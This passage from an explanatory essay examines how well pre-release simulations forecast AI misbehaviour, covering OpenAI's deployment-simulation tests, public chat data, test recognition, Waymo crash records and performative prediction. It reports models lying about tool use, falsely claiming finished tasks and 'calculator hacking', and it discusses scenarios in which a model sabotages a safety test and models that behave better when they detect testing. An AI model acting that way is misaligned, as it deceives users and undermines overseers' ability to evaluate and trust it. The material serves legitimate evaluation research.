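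The forecasts apply only to ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, access through other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so if they missed half of all lies, both figures would be too low but could still agree.

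OpenAI estimates that these experiments can't forecast failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. By the 3/n bound, a million replies without a failure can't rule out a rate of three in a million.

The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind. Assuming that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, they conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The only evidence for that assumption is that the search found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that release. But calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in these releases,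 so a rarer one might have been harder to find.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model use the real services could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI staff had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and had the next model, GPT-5.5, redo the last part of each.

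To measure realism, they showed another model the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it can't tell, it will choose the simulated ending half the time. At first it did so in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5% when the tool simulator also received:

- the original run, so that it could repeat a result or an error message when the new agent issued the same command;
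- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands for real;
- a database of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

The code copy addresses edited histories that no longer match the state of the software. The original run helps less as the new agent's path moves away from the original path, which is also when an evaluator most needs realistic responses.

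The 49.5% is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the judge may just have been a poor one. The two endings were written by different models and used different tools, yet the judge could not use either difference to tell them apart. The comparison of misbehaviour rates is more useful. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but neither publication compares that forecast with what GPT-5.5 later did.

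### Forecasts from old public conversations

Because outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the chat forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older models. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

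In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked at where the public data fail. They ranked five OpenAI models by their rates in each category, and the rankings from WildChat and real use had an average rank correlation of 0.57. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have no more than two user messages, so they contain few of the situations an agent meets.

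Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The agreement is surprising because Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about rare and serious failures.

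### When a model can recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results won't predict its behaviour in use. This is a further kind of distribution shift: the test inputs contain a cue that real inputs lack, and adding more inputs with the same cue doesn't help. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable several tests were, using conversations and task runs by GPT-5.2:

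| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Its reasoning considers how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics competitions and scenarios designed to elicit deception from a model. The separate copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real use came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help.

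The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one set of scenarios, about sabotaging a safety test, where 43.7% of runs mentioned the test. In the other deception scenarios, the figure was between 0% and 14%. Also, a model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. The separate copy classified every SWE-bench run as a test, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while working on those tasks.

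These figures don't fully cover the forecasts, because in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. In a forecast, a candidate model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. The two lower rows also depend on the models' written reasoning, so they would not include a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

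### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a longer public record of real use than most other systems that act step by step. The newest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers.

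Waymo has since extended the count using the same methods, reporting 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The distance is close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the miles come from many versions of the software.

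The human rate comes from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road that Waymo used, excluding freeways. The researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

This comparison group supports a claim about replacing average human driving on those streets. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive person. Waymo has studied such a driver in simulated collisions, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of real ones without knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody knows that. The mileage data also can't be broken down by time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at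 night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving then, the comparison understates how safe they are relative to human drivers.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. They counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

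The results vary a lot between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crashes and different years, and they use different comparison groups. For the IIHS figure, Teoh and colleagues used drivers in the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its human rate towards the streets its cars use.

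Injury figures need another adjustment, because a driverless car may be empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes, 44% of those with a passenger aboard the driverless car, and 66% of the human ones. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between the driverless and human injury figures. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but that part of the difference doesn't come from better driving.

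All these studies compare a fleet with human drivers rather than with its developers' predictions before release. They are good evidence of how these cars have performed in these cities, but they can't show whether Waymo's simulators would correctly predict crash rates for a new version or a city with snow.

### How release changes later inputs

Even a forecast that was right on the day of release can become wrong because of the release itself. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this effect for models that make predictions about people. They replace the fixed distribution of ordinary machine learning with a distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the deployed model. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on example $z$, its loss in use is

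$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A test before release uses examples from $\mathcal D(\theta_0)$ instead, where $\theta_0$ is the previous model.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 10% of a group would default at the normal interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. A model trained on past loans predicts that 10% will default, but 15% do. After retraining, the model predicts 15%, but 17.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 20%, where it would match the actual default rate.

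Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable because it is optimal for the distribution it produces. In this example, the stable prediction is perfectly accurate, but twice as many people default as at the normal interest rate. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of real risk, each retraining would increase the error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the distributions those models cause.

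In deployment simulation, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ corresponds to people's conversations with the new model. The comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 prefixes measured part of this effect, but the GPT-5.4 conversations came from the second and third weeks after release. By then, people who need months to learn what a model can do, or to trust it with harder work, had hardly begun to change their behaviour.

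Slow changes can also reverse the ranking of two policies. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that does one task a day. It earns 10 points if it runs and 8 if it walks, but running wears out its motors and lowers all its later scores. If each day of running lowers every later score by 1%, the running robot's total is higher for the first 47 days and lower after that, so anyone who chose between the policies after a one-month trial would pick the wrong one for long-term use.

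Chandak and colleagues propose a way to forecast such effects from past data. They first use importance weights to estimate how well a policy would have done in each past period. They then apply a second set of weights, because the changes between periods came from the policy in use at the time. If the robot has mostly been running, its past walking scores will show a decline that walking did not cause. They use the corrected figures to estimate how a policy's performance in one period depends on its performance in the period before.

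The method assumes that things keep changing in the same way and that a policy's past performance is enough to predict its next result. Without some such assumption, past data can't give a useful forecast. The shop could predict the effect of its agent's mistakes if the mistakes drove away the same share of customers every month, but not if nothing happened for a year and then a newspaper ran a story about the garden hose.
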